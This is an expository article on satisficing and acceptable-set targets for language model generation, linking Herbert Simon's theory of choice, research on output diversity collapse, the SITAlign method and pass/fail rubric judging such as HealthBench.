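# Acceptable-set and satisficing targets for language model generation

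## An acceptable set as the target for generation

An acceptable-set target defines what a language model should produce when a request has many good answers. Each response must be good enough, and responses to repeated requests should range widely across the set of good-enough answers. A conventional target instead directs the model towards the highest-scoring response. The idea of choosing an option that is good enough goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who called it satisficing. Its use with language models responds to a more recent complaint that a chatbot asked for slogans in ten separate conversations gives roughly the same one each time.

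### A model as a distribution over responses

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. Each reply a user sees is one random draw from this distribution. Users and developers can adjust the sampling by raising the "temperature", which flattens the probabilities, or by setting "top-p", which cuts off the least likely continuations at each step.

In an invented example, the prompt asks for a one-line toast for a retiring colleague, and the model has only five possible responses.

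| Response | Content | Reference probability | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | a joke about alarm clocks | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| y2 | thanks for the years of work together | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| y3 | the alarm-clock joke in different words | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| y4 | a wish for long travels | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| y5 | congratulations on the wedding | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The reference probabilities come from the reference model, which is the model before the training step under discussion. The scores come from a reward model, a separate model that gives each response a number meant to track its quality.

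Developers use such scores in reinforcement learning. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update raises the probability of responses that scored well. Since unrestrained training of this kind can wreck a model's fluency, developers often add a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from the reference model's. Training then maximizes

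J(π) = (average reward under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the known solution to this problem. If training succeeds perfectly, the final probabilities are

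π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / ζ,

with R the reward and ζ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The exponential matters a great deal here. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two otherwise equal responses about 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

The good toasts differ in score by much less than that, but at β = 0.001, y2 still ends up roughly 220,000 times as likely as y4. The alarm-clock joke y1, which began at 60%, turns up about once in 160 million replies. At β = 0.1, y1 has a probability of 0.64 and y2 has one of 0.26, close to where they began, while the wedding toast drops below 0.001. The penalty can therefore preserve variety only if β is large compared with the differences in score among the good responses.

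Without the penalty, the target is the single best response. A maximizer always returns y2 because it scores 0.01 higher than y4.

A score lead of 0.01 probably doesn't mean anything. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human quality ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts and compared the averages with the scores of six highly ranked reward models. The correlation between human and model scores was weaker among responses that people had rated as similar in quality. Some of that drop is a statistical effect, because narrowing the range of quality weakens almost any correlation. Still, a maximizer relies on the score to choose between responses of nearly equal quality, where the score tracks human opinion least well.

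### How much sameness there is

Diversity collapse occurs when a trained model concentrates its probability on a few of the acceptable responses. Jiang and colleagues made the best-known recent measurement of sameness on open-ended prompts. They extracted about 26,000 queries with no single right answer from logs of real chatbot conversations, then sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 of these queries, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and measured the similarity between embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical. For the 25 models in the main analysis, the average similarity among one model's responses to one query exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

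What those figures show depends on how similar two replies to the same prompt should be. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) obtained nearly the same within-model figure, 0.805, from 15 newer models on a set of metaphor prompts. They accept the measurement but dispute the baseline. The original study compared its figures with those for pairs of responses to unrelated prompts, which have a median similarity of about 0.11. But two replies to one prompt share a topic, and usually a length and a tone, even when their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues paired same-prompt responses that expressed different ideas, the median was already 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as that, so some excess similarity remains, but considerably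 less than the original comparison suggested.

They also used a language model to label what each of 750 metaphors compared time to, and 80.5% of the responses used a river. The rest were spread across many less common comparisons, including pickpockets, weavers, glaciers and candles. This count is more useful for an acceptable-set target than any average similarity, because it shows that the alternatives already have some probability. It does not show that models' answers are less varied than people's, since the river is a very old human metaphor for time and nobody in this dispute has a sound sample of human answers to the same prompts.

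*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) offers a rough human comparison. It counts two responses as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with the same plot and new names counts once. A meaning class is a group of responses that are equivalent in this sense. In the toast example, y1 and y3 form one class, and y2, y4 and y5 each form their own.

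Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to make these judgments (it matched human labels on 79 of 100 held-out pairs), then drew ten responses per prompt from 20 models of the time. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 classes in ten draws and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76. The researchers also wrote eight answers to each of 100 prompts, and these were more varied than most models' answers. The writers all worked or studied at one university, which should make their answers more alike than the public's, but they also knew what the benchmark was for, which may have led them to vary their answers more. The most varied model was the small Llama 3.2 1B, with 6.74 classes, but it scored below GPT-4o on a measure that combined novelty with quality because many of its distinct answers were poor.

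Newer models still repeat themselves. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared releases from five open-weight model families between 2024 and 2026 on 25 measures of content, wording and layout. Responses from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while responses from different models moved further apart on 14 of 21. An acceptable-set target concerns a single model's distribution, so the relevant trend is the one within models, which is toward less variety. The cause is unclear because model sizes also varied somewhat from year to year. The paper gives another reason to distrust embeddings as a measure of similarity. Across 90 pairs of responses, embedding similarity correlated with human judgments of shared meaning at only 0.42, compared with 0.61 for a method that matched the responses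 sentence by sentence.

### The boundary and the sampling rule

The acceptable set, A(x), contains the responses to prompt x that count as good enough. The boundary is the rule that decides membership. If the boundary for the toast prompt is a reward score of at least 0.75, then A(x) = {y1, y2, y3, y4}, which excludes the wedding toast.

The acceptance mass, Z, is the total probability that a model gives to acceptable responses:

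Z(x) = Σ π(y|x), summed over all y in A(x).

For the reference model this is 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.90, so one toast in ten will congratulate the retiree on a wedding. To see how the model spreads its probability among the good toasts, divide by Z:

q(y|x) = π(y|x) / Z(x) for y in A(x), and 0 otherwise.

The results are about 0.667 for y1, 0.222 for y2, 0.089 for y3 and 0.022 for y4. This is the filtered reference distribution, which is the reference model restricted to acceptable responses and rescaled. Filtering preserves relative probabilities, so y1 is still three times as likely as y2.

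Z and q can vary independently, so a set target needs two specifications. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, make this point for mathematics problems, where a checker gives each solution a reward of 1 or 0. The average reward is then Z, which reaches its maximum of 1 for any model that puts all its probability inside the set, however that probability is divided. A model that always returns y2 scores 1, as does one that always returns y4 or one that gives each of the four good toasts a probability of 0.25. The pass/fail reward is the same for all these models, although in practice training tends to drift towards the concentrated ones. A developer who wants breadth therefore has to specify a sampling rule separately, which is the probability distribution the model should follow among acceptable responses.

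A sampling rule with no boundary around the acceptable set fails in the opposite way. Giving all five toasts equal probability increases diversity, but it also raises the rate of wedding congratulations from 10% to 20%.

Distinguishing Z from q also changes how one reads reports of lost diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers published checkpoints from each stage of training. On story prompts, 16 samples from the base model amounted to about 6.9 effectively distinct responses. After all of post-training, they amounted to about 2.6, although a language model judge preferred the post-trained models' stories in more than 97% of comparisons.

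For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the lost variety was worth keeping by comparing diversity among all responses with diversity among correct ones. On IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the decline remained among correct responses. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% remained, so by this measure nearly all the lost variety was wrong code. Only a decline in diversity among acceptable responses counts as diversity collapse. Stories have no such checker, so we can't divide the fall from 6.9 to 2.6 in the same way without first defining which stories are acceptable.

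### Which requests the framing suits

An acceptable-set target makes most sense when several different answers would each serve the person asking. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight types by what counts as a meaningful difference between two responses.

| Type of request | Example | What may usefully differ |
|---|---|---|
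| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | nothing |
| Many correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country. | the answer |
| Random choice | Roll a make-believe six-sided die. | the option drawn |
| Problem with a checkable solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | the method |
| Open design problem | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy. | the approach |
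| Encyclopedic question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | the factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle. | tone, genre, theme, structure |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | the viewpoint |

These distinctions seem to match ordinary judgment fairly well. Eleven people judged without guidance whether pairs of responses differed meaningfully, and another eleven did so using the definitions for each type. The majority verdicts of the two groups correlated at 0.90. Agreement between individual raters was lowest for creative writing, at 74%, compared with 99% for questions with one correct answer. This is awkward because creative requests most need the acceptable-set framing.

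A question with one right answer is a limiting case of the framework. Many strings correctly answer the question about the largest Spanish-speaking country, from "Mexico" to a full paragraph, so the acceptable set is still large. But they all belong to a single meaning class, so sampling broadly within the set can change only the wording.

The number of classes in the divisor question depends on how a class is defined. The number 196 has nine divisors, so if the final answer defines the class, all correct solutions belong to one class. For a tutoring system, the test that Zhang and colleagues use would put two solutions with different methods in different classes, because a student who has seen one method may well learn something from the other.

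## Satisficing as a theory of choice

Economists in the 1950s usually described a rational person as someone who ranks every available option and chooses the top one. Herbert Simon thought people couldn't do this in any choice of real complexity, and proposed satisficing as a description of what they do instead. His theory includes the boundary of an acceptable set in nearly its present form, but has much less about the sampling rule.

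### Simon's model

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) notes that a person who maximizes must know which outcomes each option could lead to, rank all the outcomes on one scale and, in most versions of the theory, know their probabilities. Simon found no evidence that people perform these computations in complex situations, so he looked for simplifications that would still lead to sensible choices.

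Simon replaced the scale of values with a payoff function V that takes only two values. V(s) is 1 if the outcome s is satisfactory and 0 if it isn't, and the aspiration level is the standard that separates the two. In his example, a person selling a house counts any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. The chooser looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory and can stop after finding one, without checking whether another is better. This can greatly shorten the search. In chess, the next sixteen moves from a middle-game position, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. Simon looked only for a move that led to a clearly good result in two such positions, and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

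An obvious objection is that the seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, although both prices are satisfactory. Simon answered that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He also argued that using only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, may be a fair approximation when gains above the standard matter little. Neither answer helps much if the seller has both offers at once and needs the money.

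Many choices involve several values with no common unit. Someone comparing jobs may care about salary, climate and prestige. Simon gives each component its own threshold, so that an outcome is satisfactory if

V_i ≥ k_i for every component i.

The job seeker never has to decide how much salary a better climate is worth. But the rule is rigid, because a job with a huge salary fails if its climate is slightly below the threshold, even though a job that barely clears every threshold passes. A rubric, a list of explicit criteria that a response either meets or fails, has the same form and the same rigidity if a response must meet all of them.

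People often examine options one after another, and Simon's chooser takes the first satisfactory one. Over a series of choices, the chooser's standard, or aspiration level, rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Simon called this principle vague and did not commit to a formula. A chooser who finds nothing satisfactory can also search more widely, and persistent choosers widen their search further before they lower their standards.

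Simon expected these adjustments to the standard to leave the chooser with close to one satisfactory option, because a rising standard excludes more options. In the toast example, raising the cutoff from 0.75 to 0.815 leaves only y2, the maximizer's answer. To preserve breadth, an acceptable-set target needs a standard that stays fixed when good responses are plentiful.

Simon introduced the word "satisfice" in this sense a year later, in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956). He imagined a simple organism that wanders until it sees food. It only needs to find a path that meets each of its needs at some adequate level, so it doesn't have to rank every path. Its chances depend heavily on how common food is and how far it can see. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's account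 of rationality. A crude search rule does well where good options are common, as with the toast prompt, where nine random draws in ten are good enough.

### An experiment on when people stop

Data on final choices alone can't test satisficing well, because any set of final choices fits the theory under some order of search. A person who takes a poor option may never have looked at the better one. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, addressed this problem by recording what people had selected while they were still searching.

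Their subjects were undergraduates at New York University who chose among amounts of money. Each option was an arithmetic problem written in words, with three or seven additions and subtractions, and its answer was the prize in dollars. Each screen showed 10, 20 or 40 options. The prizes averaged about $4 and never exceeded $35, and the students saw a graph of the distribution beforehand. More money is always better, so the experimenters knew which option was best, but the students had to do the arithmetic to find it.

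In the plain version, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option in almost 38% of rounds, which lost them an average of $3.12 a round. In another version, 76 students could change their selection whenever they liked, and the prize for a round was whatever they had selected at a random moment within two minutes. They therefore had an incentive to always select the best option they had found so far, so the sequence of selections traces their search.

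The students behaved much as Simon's theory predicts. They nearly always switched from a lower sum to a higher one, as people do if they work out one option at a time and keep the best. For 68 of the 76 students, this pattern was clearly stronger than random clicking would produce. They also tended to stop once they held an option above a certain value, called the reservation level, the economists' term for an aspiration level in search. A stopping rule with one fixed level for each type of screen matched about 86% of decisions to stop or continue when the sums were short and 78% when they were long, compared with 50% for random stopping. Estimating the levels from the same decisions slightly inflates these figures.

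Students missed the best option in 81% of the hardest rounds. A model that assumed they looked at every option and simply got the arithmetic wrong predicted 44%.

The results from the plain version show how the stopping level varied with the task.

| Options on screen | Length of sums | Rounds in which students missed the best option | Estimated stopping level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | short | 7% | $10.05 |
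| 10 | long | 24% | $8.41 |
| 20 | short | 22% | $11.73 |
| 20 | long | 56% | $8.39 |
| 40 | short | 29% | $16.38 |
| 40 | long | 65% | $10.39 |

### Maximizing with search costs

A critic can accept these findings and still deny that satisficing is a separate kind of rationality. Looking at another option takes time and effort, and a maximizer who accounts for both will also stop early. Simon's own appendix contains such a case. If the house seller knows the distribution of future offers, he maximizes his expected price by accepting any offer that meets a threshold, which on each day equals the amount he can expect to get by not selling that day. If tomorrow is the last day, when he will have to take whatever comes, and tomorrow's best offer averages $17,000, he should refuse anything lower today.

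Simon replied that the seller needs almost complete information about future offers to work out this price. A real seller sets a high price, watches the offers and adjusts. People generally don't know what further search will cost them, so they can't follow an instruction to search optimally. In his Nobel lecture (1978), Simon said that people can satisfice by finding either the exact optimum of a simplified problem or an acceptable solution to a more realistic one, and that neither approach is better in general. A language model trained to maximize a reward score is an example of the first approach, because the score is a simplified version of what people want.

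The experiment with sums offers a partial test, because the optimal stopping level is computable there. Caplin and colleagues show that in the plain version the optimal level u solves

∫ (z − u) dF(z) = c, with the integral running over all values z above u,

where F is the distribution of prizes and c is the expected cost of working out one more option. The left side is the expected gain from one more look at an option when the chooser already holds one worth u. Longer sums raise c and should lower u, and the students did lower it. But the number of options on the screen doesn't appear in the equation, and with short sums the students raised their level from $10.05 on the smallest screens to $16.38 on the largest.

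The equation also gives the cost that would make each of those levels optimal. For students who care only about expected money, that cost is about 32 cents per short sum on a screen of ten and about 6 cents on a screen of forty. It's hard to see why the cost of the same arithmetic should fall by a factor of five. The researchers suggest that students may have carried over a habit from everyday life, where exploring a larger selection teaches you more about what is available. The students do seem to respond sensibly to difficulty, but a rule of thumb fits the whole pattern better than exact optimization does. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure and found a stopping rule that combined features of optimal search and satisficing.

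### When the better option is at hand

How people search doesn't settle how they ought to choose. The philosopher Chris Tucker reports a consensus that someone who doesn't know all their options may take the best one they know of, provided it is good enough. Philosophers disagree about whether someone may settle for a good enough option when they know of a better one they could have without giving anything up. According to Metapsychology's review of *Satisficing and Maximizing*, a 2004 collection of essays, David Schmidtz distinguishes satisficers, who stop searching because the option in hand is good enough, from people who stop because more searching would take too long and who may still be optimizing under a time constraint.

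Michael Slote defended satisficing in his lecture *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* and his book *Beyond Optimizing* (1989). He argued that a rational person may seek less than the best for herself and sometimes even reject a better option that is available. Hurka retells one of Slote's examples in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*. You have had a good lunch and are not hungry, but you would enjoy a chocolate bar, and free ones are close by. On a maximizing view you act wrongly if you don't get one, which seems absurd.

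Hurka accepts this verdict for pleasure and contentment when the standard is absolute. In his view, nobody is required to make a reasonably content person more content. He rejects it for these values when the standard is comparative, meaning that "good enough" is close enough to the best available. The same distinction applies to a boundary for acceptable toasts. An absolute cutoff of 0.75 may reject every response, while a comparative rule that accepts anything within 0.05 of the best always accepts at least one, even if all of them are poor.

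The chocolate example is less simple than it looks, because fetching the bar takes some effort and eating it may spoil dinner. If the bar is already in your hand and eating it has no bad effects, it is harder to explain why you would put it down. Pettit and Slote debate this point in *Satisficing Consequentialism* (1984). Pettit argues that a satisficing policy is irrational unless some special reason supports it. If you judge one option better, you have a reason to take it, and without a special reason you have nothing to weigh against it.

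A defender of Slote can answer that the chooser has a reason to take the lesser option, such as a liking for moderation. But *We Are Optimizers* objects that giving the lesser option a special value makes it the best option in that respect, so the chooser is optimizing again. By 1989 Slote was relying on such a reason: the person needs nothing more. Tucker argues that people who take less because a competing reason moves them are not satisficing at all. If the defender offers no reason, the choice looks arbitrary.

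The critics' argument also has a weakness, because if they treat every motive for taking less as one more value to be maximized, no choice could count against them. They can always do this formally, since any satisficer maximizes Simon's two-valued payoff. Nor does having a reason to take the better option make it irrational not to take it. The pleasure of a snack may justify a walk to the kitchen without requiring one. Weber observes in *A New Defense of Satisficing* that people often justify what they do by calling it adequate, without claiming that it was best. This is only weak evidence, because "good enough" may be short for "not worth more trouble". Maximizing also gives no guidance when there is a better option than every option, which may well be true of stories and speeches. Many philosophers think that a person can then rationally settle for something sufficiently good.

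I don't need to be right about chocolate to justify an acceptable-set target, and neither does a developer.

Pettit's condition requires a positive reason to pass over the higher-ranked option, and a developer has at least two. First, human ratings collected by Jiang and colleagues suggest that small differences in reward score are a poor guide to which response people would prefer. Second, variety across many replies is a benefit that the score of a single reply doesn't measure. A developer who includes variety in the training objective is maximizing over distributions of responses while satisficing over individual ones.

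### Search order and picking

Simon's theory still leaves open which option is chosen when several meet the standard. If the satisficer takes the first one, the result depends on the order of search. With a standard of 0.75, a satisficer who reads the toast table from the top always returns y1, while one who reads from the bottom rejects the wedding toast and returns y4. Simon acknowledged this difficulty in chess, where a player who finds one forced mate doesn't usually look for another. Simon had no theory of which mate the player would find first. The problem doesn't arise in a house sale, because the buyers' arrival sets the order.

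Search order clearly affected students' choices in the experiment with sums. In the version with changing selections, about 53% of the students searched from the top of the screen to the bottom, and they did worse when the best option was near the bottom. When Caplin and colleagues mixed sums of different lengths, students also tended to search from simple sums to complex ones. Reutskaja and colleagues found that people looked more often at certain regions of a display, which biased their choices. *A Satisficing Choice Model*, a study of consumers, therefore uses data on what people looked at as well as what they chose.

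Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, analyze satisficing when the order of search is random. If every option is above the reservation level, the choice is random. If every option is below it, the chooser examines them all and takes the best, so the choice is fixed. A satisficer's choices therefore vary only because the order of search varies. When a language model draws responses until one passes, that order depends on the model's probabilities. A quantilizer's rule is itself random, since it samples from a top fraction of options.

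Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, in *Picking and Choosing* (1977), examine "picking", which is selection without a reason to prefer one option. They reserve "choosing" for selection based on a preference. A shopper who wants one of several identical soup cans has no reason to prefer any of them, so she picks one, as shoppers do every day. The donkey in the story of Buridan's ass faces the same problem and starves between two equal piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

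Selecting between y1 and y3, the same joke in different words, is close to pure picking. The joke and the wish for long travels differ in ways that the person giving the toast may care about. Without information about that person, a model has no basis for choosing between them and can only pick, although the person might choose if shown both. If the 0.01 by which y2 outscores y4 reflects a real difference in quality, returning y4 is the kind of satisficing that Slote and his critics debate, rather than picking.

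Picking also concerns a single choice, so a shopper who takes the leftmost can every time makes no mistake. Likewise, a model that returns y1 to everyone always meets Simon's standard.

### SITAlign

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's thresholds to language models. It introduces SITAlign, a method that steers a model as it generates text, without further training. People want a response to have several qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A common approach scores each quality with its own reward model and maximizes a weighted sum. SITAlign maximizes one primary score and requires the others only to reach a threshold.

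To test whether a threshold made sense, the researchers generated 20 responses per prompt with a small open model and scored them for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the responses that scored −12 or higher to be harmless. This is decent support for a cutoff on harmlessness, though a few harmful responses still get through, and it isn't obvious that qualities such as humour also have a point beyond which more adds little.

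A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Let s be the prompt and the text so far, and z a possible next token. Q_i(s,z) is the expected score of the finished response on quality i if z comes next. At each step, SITAlign seeks the distribution π over next tokens that solves

maximize E[Q₁(s,z)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

subject to E[Q_i(s,z)] ≥ k_i for i = 2, …, N,

where Q₁ belongs to the primary objective and the k_i are the thresholds. The solution has the form

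π(z|s) ∝ π_ref(z|s) · exp[(Q₁ + λ₂Q₂ + … + λ_N Q_N)/β].

The objective is again a weighted sum, but the user sets thresholds instead of weights. Each weight λ_i depends on its threshold. It is zero if the model would exceed the threshold anyway, and positive if the threshold forces a change in the output. The user specifies how harmless a response must be and doesn't have to decide how much helpfulness a unit of harmlessness is worth. Solving the problem exactly at every token would be too slow, so SITAlign considers ten candidate tokens, estimates the Q values from sampled continuations and approximates the weights. Its responses therefore meet the thresholds only approximately.

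The experiments covered three combinations on models with about seven billion parameters: helpfulness with a threshold on harmlessness, helpfulness with a threshold on humour, and summary quality with a threshold on faithfulness. GPT-4 compared the responses with those of a baseline model, and each threshold corresponded to winning or tying half of these comparisons on the secondary quality. On the win-or-tie rate for helpfulness, SITAlign beat MOD, a method that maximizes a weighted combination of scores, by 22.3% in the harmlessness task and about 10% in the humour task.

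MOD did better on the secondary qualities, as expected of a method that keeps trying to increase them. With more weight on helpfulness, it would presumably have lost some of that lead and narrowed the gap in helpfulness. The comparison therefore shows that SITAlign can hold a secondary quality near a chosen level, but it is weaker evidence that SITAlign offers a better trade-off. As the thresholds were raised, the secondary quality improved and then levelled off, while helpfulness fell.

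SITAlign's thresholds apply to expected scores, so they don't draw a boundary around individual responses. The average reward of the toast model is

0.60 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.82 + 0.08 × 0.78 + 0.02 × 0.81 + 0.10 × 0.30 ≈ 0.753.

The reference model already meets an average standard of 0.75, even though one reply in ten congratulates the retiree on a wedding.

SITAlign satisfices on secondary criteria but still maximizes its primary objective. Suppose the toast scores measure helpfulness and all five toasts easily meet the harmlessness threshold. The threshold then has no effect, leaving the ordinary trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. When applied to whole responses with a small β, that trade-off gives y4 almost no probability, even though it is a good toast.

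## Setting the boundary with pass/fail rubrics

Separating acceptable responses from unacceptable ones requires a test that each response passes or fails by itself, whereas SITAlign sets thresholds on average scores. A developer can build such a test by writing a rubric of what a good response must do, having a judge mark each item as met or unmet, and combining the marks into one pass/fail result.

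A rubric for the retirement toast might have five criteria: the toast suits a retirement, fits on one line, sounds warm, is easy to say aloud and has no grammatical errors. Suppose y1 to y4 meet all five, and the wedding toast, y5, meets all but the first.

### Writing the criteria

Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark work consistently. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts the rubrics used with language models by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric calls for one overall judgment, while an analytic rubric calls for separate scores on several dimensions, such as clarity and coverage. An atomic rubric consists of yes/no questions, so it is the natural choice for a pass/fail boundary.

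HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025 to test medical answers, has an atomic rubric for each of its 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed HealthBench with 262 physicians across 60 countries. Most criteria apply to one conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries. Of the 41,180 criteria, 35,028 were specific to one conversation, and the median summary had 12 criteria.

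Expert time is expensive, so developers often have a language model write the criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model each prompt with a reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria. A small model they trained on the resulting scores reached 35.9% on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations, compared with 34.8% when trained with physicians' rubrics and 32.0% when the rubric writer had no reference answer. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", also did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

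Those results come from medicine and science, where one reference answer probably covers most of what matters, but a reference toast is only one of many good toasts. If the rubric writer is given only y1, it may list "jokes about working life" as a criterion, which would exclude y2 and y4. For creative requests, it seems safer to supply several dissimilar references and keep only the criteria that all of them meet.

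### Marking each criterion

Human marks are the usual standard for checking a model judge, but people disagree with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 marks that physicians gave on the consensus criteria. Usually two physicians marked the same response on the same criterion, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Harsh or lenient markers explain little of this, since removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Missing context and ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Better prompts may therefore help a little, but these categories explain only about 3% of the variation.

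The physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on borderline ones. Part of this pattern is automatic, because Borgohain and Mariathas used the same marks to measure both quality and agreement, so a response with a middling pass rate must have had split votes. After they corrected for this, the pattern was weaker but still present. This is a problem for setting a pass/fail boundary, because the boundary is meant to sort borderline responses.

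In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three of the cheaper current language models on yes/no criteria and found that they matched only 76% to 79% of human labels on chemistry answers and 70% to 80% on HealthBench. Physicians marked 77% of HealthBench's consensus criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with about 77% of their marks. The models were tested on a different HealthBench sample, but the comparison suggests that raw agreement is a poor measure of whether a judge can spot a failure.

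Macro-F1 is a fairer measure because it weights the judge's performance on "met" and "unmet" marks equally. GPT-4.1, HealthBench's standard judge, has a macro-F1 of 0.709 out of 1 and agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with each other.

Other studies report higher agreement. *LexRubric* (2026) found that a judge and legal experts agreed on 79% of items. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 89% agreement on reasoning problems, though two of its authors did the human marking. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a judge and three psychologists agreed on 92% of items scored 0, 1 or 2. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports 97.5%, but this is much weaker evidence because the annotators saw the judge's score and reasoning and only had to say whether these were reasonable.

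Clarifying the wording or adding a second judge may not make verdicts more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without consulting human labels made judges agree more with one another but not more with people. Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges also share mistakes. On the errors that Jev, a specialised classifier, had made with the most confidence, language models repeated its wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. A majority vote among such judges would leave most of these errors in place.

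### From marks to a verdict

Let m_i be 1 if the judge marks criterion i as met and 0 otherwise, and let w_i be the criterion's weight. A weighted sum with a cutoff accepts a response if

S(y) = Σ w_i m_i / Σ w_i ≥ c.

With equal weights, a cutoff of c = 1 requires a response to pass every criterion, and c = k/n requires it to pass at least k of n. At any cutoff below 1, passing some criteria can offset failing others, and a response is still accepted if the criteria it fails carry no more than 1 − c of the total weight.

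With equal weights and a cutoff of 0.75, the wedding toast passes because it scores 4/5 = 0.80. A developer could raise the weight of "suits a retirement" to 4 and leave the others at 1, which lowers the wedding toast's score to 4/8 = 0.50. But a toast that suits the occasion but sounds cold and has a grammatical error would then score 6/8 = 0.75 and pass. It is simpler to make "suits a retirement" mandatory and apply a cutoff to the other criteria.

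Requiring every criterion to pass looks like the obvious rule for a strict boundary, but it makes heavy demands on the judge. Suppose a good response meets ten criteria, and the judge marks each one correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The response passes all ten with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

and at least nine with probability

0.95¹⁰ + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.91.

The table gives the same calculation for less accurate judges.

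| Judge's accuracy on each criterion | Passes all ten | At least nine | At least eight | At least seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 90% | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 80% | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.88 |

At 80%, roughly the best the judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's test managed, a strict rule rejects nine good responses in ten.

The lower pass mark also lets through more faulty responses. With the 95% judge, a response that really fails one criterion passes the strict rule only 3% of the time, but it passes the nine-of-ten rule 65% of the time. That is fine if any single failure is tolerable, but serious if the failed criterion is the one about the retirement. The nine-of-ten rule is better at excluding responses with several faults, and one that fails three criteria passes only about once in 200 attempts.

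The independence assumption is doubtful. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) points out that criteria in a rubric often depend on one another, which a plain sum ignores. For example, a judge that overlooks a recommendation will probably also mark the reasons for it as missing. If errors cluster on the same responses, a good response passes all ten criteria more than 60% of the time, up to a limit of 95%.

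Rejecting good responses at random does not necessarily reduce variety. If the judge wrongly rejects each good toast 40% of the time, the developer wastes drafts, but y1 remains three times as common as y2 among those that pass. The proportions change if the judge's error rate depends on the kind of response. For example, a judge that often marks warm jokes as lacking warmth would make y1 and y3 rarer.

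### Sums, gates and pass marks

HealthBench adds up points and sets no pass mark. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) explain that each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a response should avoid. The score is the total earned divided by the total of the positive points, with results below 0 raised to 0.

One HealthBench example concerns a patient with hemophilia whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call for help at once, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for specifying a dose of clotting factor, and deducts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. A response that mentioned fluids but omitted both the call for help and the dose earned 7 − 10 = −3 points, and so scored 0. If it had included the dose, it would have scored 5/25 = 0.20. Without the deduction,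 that score would have been 0.60, even though the response left out the most urgent instruction. The penalty therefore works partly like a mandatory criterion, but only because someone made it large enough. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival benchmark, objects that physicians set HealthBench's weights without a transparent rationale.

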